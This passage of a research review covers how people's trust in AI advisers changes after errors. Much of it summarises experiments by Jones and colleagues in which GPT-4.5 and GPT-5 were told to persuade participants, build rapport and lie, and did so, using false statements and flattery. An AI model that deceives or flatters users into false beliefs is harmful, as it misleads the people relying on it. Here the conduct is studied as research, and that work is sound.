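Results vary a lot around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* includes a version of the analysis that splits decisions at the median ratings of capability and personalisation. Where AI should have been most welcome, people favoured it by 0.20 on average. But the 80% prediction interval, where the result of a similar new study would probably fall, ran from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study could easily find aversion even under those conditions.

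The meta-analysis also gives some evidence against the idea that people favour algorithms mainly when they make real judgments. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of algorithms was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. The difference between attitudes and behaviour doesn't exactly match the difference between imaginary and real judgments, because people can report an attitude towards a real adviser or make a choice in an imaginary situation.

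The analysis cannot show how people react to errors. The supplement lists the study features that the researchers tested, including whether the AI was a robot, whether the outcome was an attitude or a behaviour, and how many people in the country used the internet. The list does not include whether participants had seen the AI make a mistake or received any feedback on its accuracy. The analysis includes both the 2015 betting experiments and the 2019 experiments on identical advice, so it mixes people who had watched an algorithm fail with people who knew nothing about its record.

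An error might turn appreciation into aversion by making the AI seem less capable. That would fit the framework and the call-centre results, but testing it would require measuring the same people's view of the AI before and after a mistake. The effects in the meta-analysis compare AI with humans, so we can't tell from them whether a preference for humans existed before any error or developed because of one. The newest articles in the pool date from 2022, before most people had ever argued with a chatbot about its answers.

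## Do people learn from a language model's mistakes over repeated conversations?

People learn from a chatbot's mistakes when they find out the right answers afterwards. Otherwise, a chatbot that has always been wrong can persuade them about as well as one that has always been right. The evidence comes mainly from the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the most direct test so far of how an AI's track record affects people who argue with it instead of just receiving its answer.

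### How the experiments built a track record

In all four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions alone and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched answers.

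The choice of early questions affects what the results mean. Each participant had answered two of the four correctly and two incorrectly, and had felt confident about all of them. Whatever its record, the adviser agreed with two of her answers and disagreed with two. An adviser that was always right disputed her two wrong answers, while one that was always wrong disputed her two right answers and endorsed the wrong ones. If she never learned the correct answers, the two advisers would look much the same to her.

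GPT-4.5 was the adviser in the first three experiments. The researchers instructed it to be as persuasive as possible, to build rapport and to lie if that helped. It could refer to its earlier conversations with the same person. Participants read that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. The conversations were brief, averaging about six messages and just over a minute in the first experiment.

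These were the shares of participants who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question:

| Experiment and adviser | Did participants learn the answers? | Adviser right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
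| 3: One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, people were unsure about the last question, and an estimated 40% would have switched out of indecision alone. In the third, they were nearly certain, and this chance baseline was under 3%. When people knew about the errors of an always-wrong adviser, 61% switched in the first experiment and 21% in the third. Those rates are closer than they look, at about 21 and 18 points above chance, although only the first is significantly above it.

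### When participants learned the answers

The 123 students in the first experiment acted on what they learned about the advisers. When the always-right adviser disagreed with them, 80% switched answers in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The share fell from 77% to 54% for the adviser that was right half the time. It started lower for the always-wrong adviser and fell by a similar amount.

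On the fifth question, the gap between 95% and 61% was too large to be chance. The group whose adviser had been right twice had a switching rate of 80%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups' rates. Each group had only 37 to 44 students, so this experiment can't show how much difference two errors in four make.

The adviser's last answer was right for about half of the students and wrong for the rest. Students whose adviser had always been right until then had no earlier mistakes to warn them, and 96% of those who heard a false answer adopted it. Across all three groups, average confidence rose from 21 to 76 over the last conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

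### When nobody told them the answers

Jones and colleagues expected people to detect a bad adviser to some extent even without seeing the right answers. The adviser might, for example, contradict itself or argue against something they knew well. This prediction failed in the second experiment, which repeated the first with 128 students and no feedback. About nine in ten students switched answers on the last question whatever the adviser's record had been, which is close to the rate for an adviser with four confirmed successes in the first experiment.

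The second experiment had some weaknesses. So many people switched that a good record could raise the figure only a little further. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the margin of error for the difference between the always-right and always-wrong advisers at about 13 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also ran the two experiments at different times, so the students in them may have differed.

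The third experiment dealt with most of this by randomly assigning 420 students to see the answers or not. It also made persuasion much harder, because the adviser had to talk each student out of the correct answer they were most confident in (95 out of 100 on average). The adviser still persuaded 67% of students who had seen it get four answers right, compared with 21% of those who had seen it get four wrong. Among students who never saw the answers, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% and the always-right one 38%, though the difference could easily be chance.

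Each of those two groups had about 50 students, so a bad record could have lowered persuasion by as much as about 10 points or raised it by as much as about 30. Students may therefore have learned a little from errors that nobody confirmed, but any drop in persuasion was much smaller than the 46-point gap among students who saw the answers.

The effect of confirming errors is clearest among students whose advisers had the same record. In the third experiment, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% of students who did not see the answers and 21% of those who did, a difference of 27 percentage points. The equivalent difference between the first two experiments was 28 points. Confirming the errors seems to have mattered about as much when people were nearly guessing as when they were nearly certain.

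A student who saw the answers also learned who had been right when she and the adviser disagreed. If the adviser was always wrong, she had been right both times, which is the most relevant evidence she could have when they disagreed again on a fifth question.

### Does conversation protect a bad adviser?

After the first experiment, Jones and colleagues suspected that a chatbot's fluency might distract people from its poor record. They tested this in the third experiment by giving half the students a one-line hint, labeled as coming from "the LLM assistant", that named an answer without any argument.

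Conversations persuaded 42% of people overall and hints persuaded 17%, but a bad record made both less persuasive. Among students who saw the answers, hints persuaded 25% after four successes and 6% after four errors. This fall was smaller in percentage points than the one for conversations, but the odds of persuading someone fell by a factor of about five for hints and eight for conversations. The difference between those factors could easily be due to chance. Measured by changes in the students' confidence, the record mattered more in conversations, but this difference was only just significant.

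The simplest explanation is that people learn whether an adviser's answers are reliable, and that an argument adds further persuasive force. If so, a chatbot's record would matter even without a personal relationship, and someone who has learned to discount its answers may still find its next argument convincing.

The researchers also used a language model to label the transcripts and looked for features associated with successful persuasion. When the chatbot argued for a false answer, 94% of its conversations contained false statements. Flattery was the most consistent predictor of success. People were more likely to agree with a chatbot that complimented them in its first message, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so it may not have caused the agreement.

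People resisted false answers partly because the chatbot sometimes gave in. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, but GPT-4.5 sometimes had to argue for day 5, and it abandoned that answer 54% of the time. Across all questions where the participant had disagreed with it, the chatbot persuaded 8% of people when it gave in and 71% when it did not. The main results include these conversations. Most of the increase in the third experiment came from the last question, so a chatbot that did not give in might have persuaded more than 21% of the students who had seen it make four errors.

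GPT-5, the adviser in the fourth experiment, never gave in during 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped six questions by then, including the sourdough one, but even on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had given in 4.6% of the time when defending a false answer.

### Why early doubts did not carry forward

Students who never saw the right answers were still more likely to accept true answers than false ones. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions, the always-right adviser persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. In the third experiment, the figures were 81% and 48%. Students with the always-wrong adviser rejected about half of the false answers, but they followed the adviser on the fifth question as often as students who had heard only true ones.

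Jones and colleagues think it more likely that participants were judging each argument separately than that they were learning to distrust the always-wrong adviser over the four conversations. In the second experiment, the difference was there in the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, and it did not grow. The results of the third experiment were less clear. The first conversation showed little difference (65% for true answers and 59% for false ones), but the gap widened over the next three, as it would if people were learning about the adviser. Any such learning had no detectable effect on what they did on the last question.

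The researchers suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A person needs less certainty to keep believing that the water goes down than to decide that the adviser gets physics wrong.

The choice of questions probably contributed too. An always-wrong adviser also agreed with two of the student's confident mistakes, and without the right answers she would have counted that in its favour. In most settings, people could recognise a bad adviser because it would disagree more often with things they are sure of.

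Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, showed that people can use this cue. They had 46 volunteers judge which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, then hear from one of four virtual advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. Half of the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback. After hundreds of rounds, the more accurate advisers had more influence on both groups, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups.

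One explanation is that people treat their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If someone is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser disagrees, she can give the adviser a 20% chance of being right. An adviser who keeps contradicting her surest answers will soon look unreliable. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) likewise found that people who knew nothing about a model's performance were influenced by how often it agreed with their confident decisions.

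Jones and colleagues deliberately balanced out this cue, so their results don't show that people can never learn how reliable a chatbot is without being told the answers. The cue works when a person's mistakes are independent of the adviser's. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that if both share a misconception, agreement makes the adviser seem more reliable than it is. This could happen with the canoe question.

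Participants were also often wrong when they felt sure. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence in the opening questionnaires, 45% were incorrect. Jones and colleagues chose confident mistakes like these as the second group of questions for conversation.

Participants who were right and confident had some protection against the chatbot's false answers. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements in which the truth of the chatbot's answer did not depend on its record. When participants were 50% confident in their first answer, the chatbot was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a false answer. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. People usually consult a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when they have the least protection against a false answer.

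Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a similar result among 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory. The researchers found no consistent advantage for chatbots arguing against the theory over chatbots arguing for it. People who talked to a chatbot promoting the theory also reported more trust in AI afterwards than people who talked to one debunking it.

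In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

### Mistakes or deception?

After the last conversation, students without feedback had some idea which advisers had been worse. In the second experiment, they rated how often the adviser had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the adviser that was always right and 4.0 for both the one that made two errors and the one that made four. This awareness had not affected how often they switched.

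Even people who knew that the adviser kept getting things wrong did not know why. Students in the first experiment rated two possible explanations: that the adviser had made errors or had incorrect information, and that somebody had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. For the always-wrong adviser, the average likelihood ratings were 5.7 out of 7 for the first explanation and 5.9 for the second. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from deliberate deception.

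The ratings are fairly weak evidence for this because both explanations could be true, and someone who had watched an adviser defend four wrong answers could reasonably think both likely. In the third experiment, students who had never seen the answers also rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one, so the way it argued may have made them suspicious.

A person who thinks a chatbot made an honest mistake about physics has little reason to doubt its answers about probability, but if she thinks someone instructed it to mislead her, she should doubt all its answers. The students' chatbot had been instructed to mislead them, but their ratings give no sign that they had concluded this.

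### Human advisers with the same record

In the fourth experiment, 123 people discussed the questions with another participant and 140 with GPT-5. The human advisers received the same instructions to persuade. The researchers assigned the advisers' positions at random, so the advisers argued against their own first answer about half the time. Everyone who received advice saw the right answers. The last question came from the same pool of confidently answered questions as the first four, which made it easier to compare early and late conversations.

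GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisers from the start. In the first conversation, 83% of people switched answers when GPT-5 disagreed with them, compared with 50% when a human adviser did. On the last question, GPT-5 was 35 percentage points less persuasive if it had been right only twice than if it had been right four times. For human advisers, this gap was 6 points, and the difference between the two gaps was statistically significant.

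This resembles the faster loss of confidence in algorithms that Dietvorst and colleagues found with forecasts, and the larger drop in the use of automated advice that Prahl and Van Swol found. The human advisers also had plenty of influence to lose, because people were about 90% confident in their answers to the last question, which gives a chance baseline of only 5%. The result is therefore probably not explained just by GPT-5 starting with more influence.

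However, GPT-5 was still at least as persuasive as the human after two errors in four. Participants could not choose their adviser, so the experiment did not fully test algorithm aversion. It also did not include an adviser that was always wrong, so a chatbot might still persuade fewer people than an equally bad human after four errors.

The effect may be larger for GPT-5 because people expect machines to be consistent, and so expect a machine's past errors to predict its future ones. Among participants with GPT-5, 94% correctly guessed that it was an AI. But participants who mistook a human adviser for an AI were about as likely to switch as those who did not (51% and 47%). This suggests that believing an adviser is a machine does not have a strong effect by itself, although the groups were small.

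The human advisers may also not have benefited from being right. Even when the researchers assigned them the true answer, 35% of their conversations contained false statements, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One adviser wrote that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". A partner who later learned that this adviser had been right might reasonably attribute the correct answer to luck.

The ratings fit this second explanation better. Participants thought that always-right humans and always-right chatbots had made errors about equally rarely. But they rated their likelihood of following the adviser in a real situation at 5.4 out of 7 for the always-right chatbot and 4.3 for the always-right human. For advisers that had been right twice, the ratings were almost the same, at 4.0 for the chatbot and 3.8 for the human. People gave the chatbot more credit for its successes, with little sign that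 they penalized it more for its failures.

Jones and colleagues write that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost, not gained. Their planned comparison supports this, because even after a perfect record, GPT-5's success rate rose only from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last. But they acknowledge that GPT-5 mostly argued for true answers in the first conversation and did so only half the time in the last, which makes the rise look smaller than it was.

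A fairer starting point is the first conversation in the group whose adviser was right half the time, where GPT-5 persuaded 74% of the people who disagreed with it. From there, the share rose to 90% after a perfect record and fell to 55% after a mixed one. The gain was about as large as the loss, but the evidence for the gain is weaker because it was no longer significant when the researchers used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the answers were true.

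The third experiment also gives some evidence that people can gain trust. When people were nearly certain of their own answer, an adviser that was always right persuaded 38% of those who never learned of its successes and 67% of those who did. The claim that people only lose trust seems to hold best when they are unsure and most would follow the chatbot anyway.

### Rewards and delayed feedback

People who use a chatbot for work or health advice have more reason to get the answer right than these participants did. The students in the first three experiments got no extra reward for correct answers, and the online participants in the fourth were paid by the hour. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which an AI gave wrong advice on difficult questions (*AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*). When the researchers rewarded accuracy and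 penalised mistakes, participants asked for the advice less often, followed it less and gave more accurate answers. But they were still much less willing to say that they didn't know than people who had no access to AI.

Money may also help people learn over time. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that language models were more persuasive than paid humans in a quiz with money at stake, but that this advantage shrank over repeated interactions. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, an always-wrong chatbot lost no influence over five conversations.

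Five short conversations in one sitting are also much less experience than months of using the same assistant. The chatbots in these experiments were trying to persuade people of answers the researchers chose, while an ordinary assistant usually makes mistakes by accident. We can't tell from these experiments whether accidental errors are easier or harder to spot. They might be easier because the assistant wouldn't be trying to defend them, or harder because nothing in the way it responds would suggest that anything was wrong.

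The kind of feedback may matter most. Participants either saw the correct answer from a trustworthy source within moments or never saw it. With the first kind of feedback, people can learn quite subtle things about an AI. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was correct, and they got immediate feedback. They improved steadily, even when the researchers had reversed the signal so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

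Everyday feedback often comes late or by accident. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated 182 conversations with language models over two weeks and later rated 71 of them again. Their trust in an answer had changed in 40 cases, and in 32 of those it had fallen. Often a related conversation, a workplace message or something they had read prompted them to reconsider. The researchers have no record of participants reconsidering the answers in the other 111 conversations.

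## How large is the penalty when people are told the AI was wrong?

People rely less on an AI after learning that it was wrong, but the drop is often small. In one recent experiment, people who had watched an AI tool fail five times in ten bid about a fifth less to use it than people who had watched it fail once. In another, participants who earned money for correct answers and got immediate feedback still followed most of a chatbot's wrong advice. It is harder to tell whether these reactions are too small, because that depends on what a sensible person would have done with the same information.

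### Bidding to use a faulty tool

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed and then saw the result. The tool failed one, three or five times, and a summary at the end gave the percentage of errors.

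Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on a series of new diagrams. They wrote their own instructions and earned $0.50 each time the tool produced the right diagram. They did not see the results of their attempts until the end of the study, so they could judge the tool only by the ten demonstrations.

Participants bid using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, a standard method in economics. Each participant enters the most she would pay, and a computer draws a random price. If the price is no higher than her bid, she pays that price and uses the tool. Otherwise she pays nothing and doesn't use it.

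This gives her a reason to bid what the chance is worth to her, say $0.30. If she bids $0.20 and the price is $0.25, she misses a bargain. If she bids $0.40 and the price is $0.35, she has to overpay.

Bids fell as the number of errors rose, and both drops were statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues did not test whether bids fell far enough. A rough benchmark is what someone would bid if she cared only about her average winnings and expected the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstrations. At a 90% success rate, she would bid 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45 for a chance at $0.50.

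| Errors in ten attempts | Benchmark bid | Average actual bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

The benchmark falls by $0.20 between one error and five, while actual bids fell by only $0.06. By this standard, people reacted less than a third as strongly as they should have. But they also bid too little in every group, especially after a single error. When the tool had just succeeded nine times out of ten, they bid an amount that would suit one that works 54% of the time.

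The benchmark is probably too simple, though. People who dislike risk will pay less for a gamble than its average winnings. Participants may also have doubted their ability to write good instructions. Someone who expects to succeed 60% of the time should bid 60% of each benchmark figure, or $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15. Those bids fall by $0.12, which is still twice the actual drop.

People also had expectations about AI before the experiment. Suppose a participant expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time and gave that expectation the same weight as ten demonstrations. After watching ten demonstrations with five failures, she would expect it to succeed (9 + 5)/20 = 70% of the time. With three failures she would expect 80%, and with one she would still expect 90%. If she also allowed for a 60% chance of writing good instructions, she would bid $0.21 after five failures, $0.24 after three and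 $0.27 after one, which are exactly the averages that Anthis and colleagues found.

No direct evidence shows that participants thought this way, and other assumptions would fit the bids equally well. But the example shows that a sensible person could have placed these bids, so they are weak evidence that people underreact to errors. The experiment also had no group that saw a perfect record, so it can't show how much the first error lowers bids.

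Asking people directly what they believe avoids the problems of risk and instructions. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or leave it to the AI. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

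The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, as confidently as if they had seen it get eight of ten answers right. One more wrong answer should lower their estimate to 8/11, or about 73%. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but by roughly half as much as the formula prescribes, which would leave this person at about 76%. Because the result covers reactions to both right and wrong answers, it is better evidence that people learn slowly than that they are lenient about mistakes.

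### Rejecting a wrong answer

Bids and estimates come before the AI has answered. In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave looked at what people do once they have a wrong answer in front of them. Their participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. (The sourdough question used by Jones and colleagues is similar.)

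Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. It had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each question, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory answered questions without feedback. Those with access to a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions, and followed 92.7% of the right answers it gave them and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with one got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Both figures include questions on which they never consulted it. They were also more confident than people without a chatbot (77 versus 65 out of 100), and receiving more wrong answers did not significantly lower their confidence.

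Haste does not seem to explain this. In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for people with no time limit. The limit did make the puzzles harder. Without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% for people with the limit and 46.9% for the others.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 online participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The rest got neither the rewards nor the feedback.

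| Outcome | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct on a question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected wrong answers about twice as often with rewards and feedback, but they still followed 57.7% of them. The rejection rate rose by 22 percentage points, which is similar to the 27-point effect of confirming errors in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, although their chatbot had always been wrong and this one was wrong about half the time.

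Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and the feedback together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Some of the improvement probably had little to do with the chatbot's record. Accuracy also rose by 22 points on the question without a chatbot, which suggests people were working harder on the puzzles. Someone who has solved a puzzle herself can reject a wrong answer without learning anything about the chatbot's reliability.

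The results for right answers support this. If people had become generally suspicious of the chatbot, they should have rejected more of its good advice too, but they followed slightly more of it. Rewards and feedback seem to have made people better at telling good answers from bad ones, which is more useful than general distrust.

The 42.3% figure may understate how much people reacted to errors. It counts only questions on which they consulted the chatbot, so it excludes later answers from anyone who stopped consulting it after bad advice. It also covers the whole session, including answers given before participants had received much feedback. The chatbot was available on six questions, so even participants who consulted it every time would have seen only about three wrong answers on average.

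Across the three experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who did better on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to follow them.

### Does it matter which questions the AI gets wrong?

AI systems sometimes fail at tasks that people find easy while succeeding at much harder ones. Anthis and colleagues expected people to penalize a tool more for failing at easy tasks, because these failures make it look unpredictable. They randomly assigned participants to see the tool fail on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

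The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be chance. The experiment was large enough to make a true difference of more than about four cents unlikely. Participants' general opinion of how useful AI is to them fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, bids were lower after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but this result came from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons.

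Other studies have found that people judge an AI more harshly for errors on easy tasks. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Papenmeier and colleagues (2022), in which people thought a model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy" than on ones described as "difficult" or "impossible". In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI meant to detect people near a railway. Missing somebody who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points. Missing somebody who was easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more, so most of the penalty came from missing a person at all.

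Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that the extra penalty arises because people judge an AI as they would judge a person. A person's failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while weak students solve 70% and 30%. If the student fails a hard problem, the chance that she is strong drops from 50% to 42%. If she fails an easy one, it drops to 14%.

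This reasoning goes wrong if the AI finds different things difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the difficulty that people expect a task to have for an AI as a weighted average:

$$\text{perceived difficulty} = \lambda \times \text{difficulty for humans} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{difficulty for the AI}$$

The closer λ is to 1, the more people assume that the AI struggles with the same things they do. The researchers gave 414 school maths problems to a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which got 82% right. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems, so failing an easy one didn't predict worse performance than failing a hard one. But after participants learned that ChatGPT had failed a problem, they lowered their expectations more when the problem was easy for humans.

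Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real cases in which Dewey had misunderstood a question. All the answers were equally useless, but some were stranger than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

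People who saw the stranger mistakes lost about 75% more trust in Dewey than people who saw the more understandable ones. When the researchers offered a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to some parenting articles, 39% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the second. Only 1.3% and 3.3% of the groups, or roughly 6 and 15 people, went on to use it, so the evidence about actual use is much weaker.

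The parents' choice of link was an action, so the conflict with Anthis and colleagues isn't just a difference between what people say and what they do. How much participants knew about the AI's overall record may explain it better. The parents saw a few failures and had to guess how good Dewey was in general. Participants in the diagram experiment saw ten attempts in order of difficulty, along with the overall error rate. If they worked out that the tool failed only on simple diagrams, they could bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving their average bid about the same.

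Judging an AI like a person can also make people too forgiving. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI, with feedback after each. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best strategy was to use humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones.

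After all 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both easy and hard problems when it had a name and a typing effect, like a commercial chatbot. Only 15% did when the researchers presented it as a "black box". People may have taken the AI's success on hard problems as proof that it was better at easy ones too, despite having seen it fail at them.

### Early errors, late errors and recovery

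A late error might do more damage than an early one because it is fresh in people's minds and no later successes offset it. Freel and colleagues tested this with 364 people who watched an AI classify 14 images, either for military security or for social media moderation. The AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. A control group saw no mistakes.

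Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. The average was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. Trust was lowest after severe mistakes at the end, averaging 2.72, but averaged 3.35 after minor ones at the end. One participant who saw an early mistake wrote that the AI had gone "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

The evidence that timing itself matters is fairly weak. The significant differences between individual groups were all in the military setting, where trust was lower after a severe mistake at the end than after no mistake or a minor one. The researchers don't report a significant difference between a severe mistake at the end and a severe one at the beginning, which is the most direct test of timing. Each combination of conditions had only about 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also measured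 trust, so it can't show whether people would have relied on the AI less.

An older study, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), used bets to follow people for longer after an error. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the truth. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was usually higher when it was right. After ten normal answers, some participants saw a run of wrong answers with high confidence scores.

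The effect on betting lasted for the rest of the session. After the 40th answer, the average bet was 6.8 cents among people who had seen no confident errors, 6.4 after one, 5.9 after three and 5.3 after five. Seeing seven or nine did not lower it further. People who had seen five had bet an average of 5.4 cents up to the 40th answer, so their bets showed no sign of recovering. They also earned 158 cents from the 19th answer onwards, compared with 207 for people who had seen none.

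These bets are an imperfect measure of reliance. Participants could bet on the AI being wrong, so a low bet showed that they were unsure of their own judgment. The questions were also about made-up facts, so participants' main clue was the confidence scores, which the confident errors had given them a reason to doubt.

The experiment also did not test how people react to a run of correct answers, because after the confident errors the AI went back to being wrong 30% of the time, and participants saw every mistake. In the river-level experiment by Leffrang and colleagues, the algorithm gave one terrible forecast and only good advice afterwards, and people's use of its advice rose again over the later rounds. Recovery may therefore depend on the AI becoming clearly more reliable than it was when it lost people's trust.

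Errors can also affect how people treat an AI on other subjects. When Dhuliawala and colleagues limited the confident errors to either maths or trivia, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that subject and by 0.5 cents on the other. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. A poor record on grammar could therefore make someone less willing to use the same assistant for travel planning, even if it is much better at that.

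Each of these experiments took place in a single sitting. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people often use tools such as search engines in bursts, and that the time between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust. If so, an error could have less effect on someone who returns to an assistant a week later than on a participant who sees its next answer within seconds.

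## Why do people miss errors that are in plain view?

In most of the experiments where reliance fell after an error, the researchers gave people the right answers. Without those answers, people have to notice the error themselves, and an error they miss gives them no reason to doubt the AI.

People's reliance on an AI may drop only slightly on average after an error, either because few of them noticed it or because many noticed and reacted mildly. Suppose an error halves the AI's influence on people who notice it and changes nothing for everyone else. If one person in five notices, the AI's influence falls by 10% on average. It would also fall by 10% if everyone noticed and relied on the AI 10% less. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out who noticed the error.

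### Errors in a chain of reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step argument about whether the situation was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in many of the arguments. An omission removed a step that the conclusion depended on, a contradiction reversed one of the argument's own claims, and a hallucination added a detail absent from both the picture and the description.

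Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Planted error | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 2.22 |

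People probably catch fewer errors than this in everyday reading, when nobody asks them to look. Some participants also reported errors in sound arguments. If 15.5% would have reported an error whatever they read, only about 28% of people really spotted an omission.

Omissions may be harder to catch because they leave nothing on the screen to notice. When the researchers gave six AI models the same task, the models also did worst on omissions. Omissions were also the most common kind of error in the models' own reasoning.

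Participants who read a flawed argument and reported an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed the error gave it 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound arguments. The whole drop in trust seems to have come from people who noticed an error.

However, the researchers could not control who noticed the errors, and people who reported one may have distrusted the system for another reason. Half of the AI's verdicts contradicted the labels that people had given the scenarios. In those cases, 27% of participants reported an error in a sound argument, compared with 4% when the AI agreed with the labels. Some people seem to have disliked the conclusion and blamed the reasoning. The averages in the table are safer evidence because the researchers assigned the arguments at random. On average, contradictions and hallucinations lowered trust by about a point, and omissions lowered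 it by less than half a point.

The verdict affected trust more than the quality of the reasoning did. Trust averaged 3.02 when the AI used an invented detail to reach the expected verdict, and 1.97 when it reached the opposite verdict by sound reasoning.

People also reported a contradiction more often when the verdict was unexpected (82%, compared with 55%). But reports of errors in sound arguments rose by nearly as much. Disagreement therefore seems to have made people more willing to find fault without making them much better at telling good reasoning from bad.

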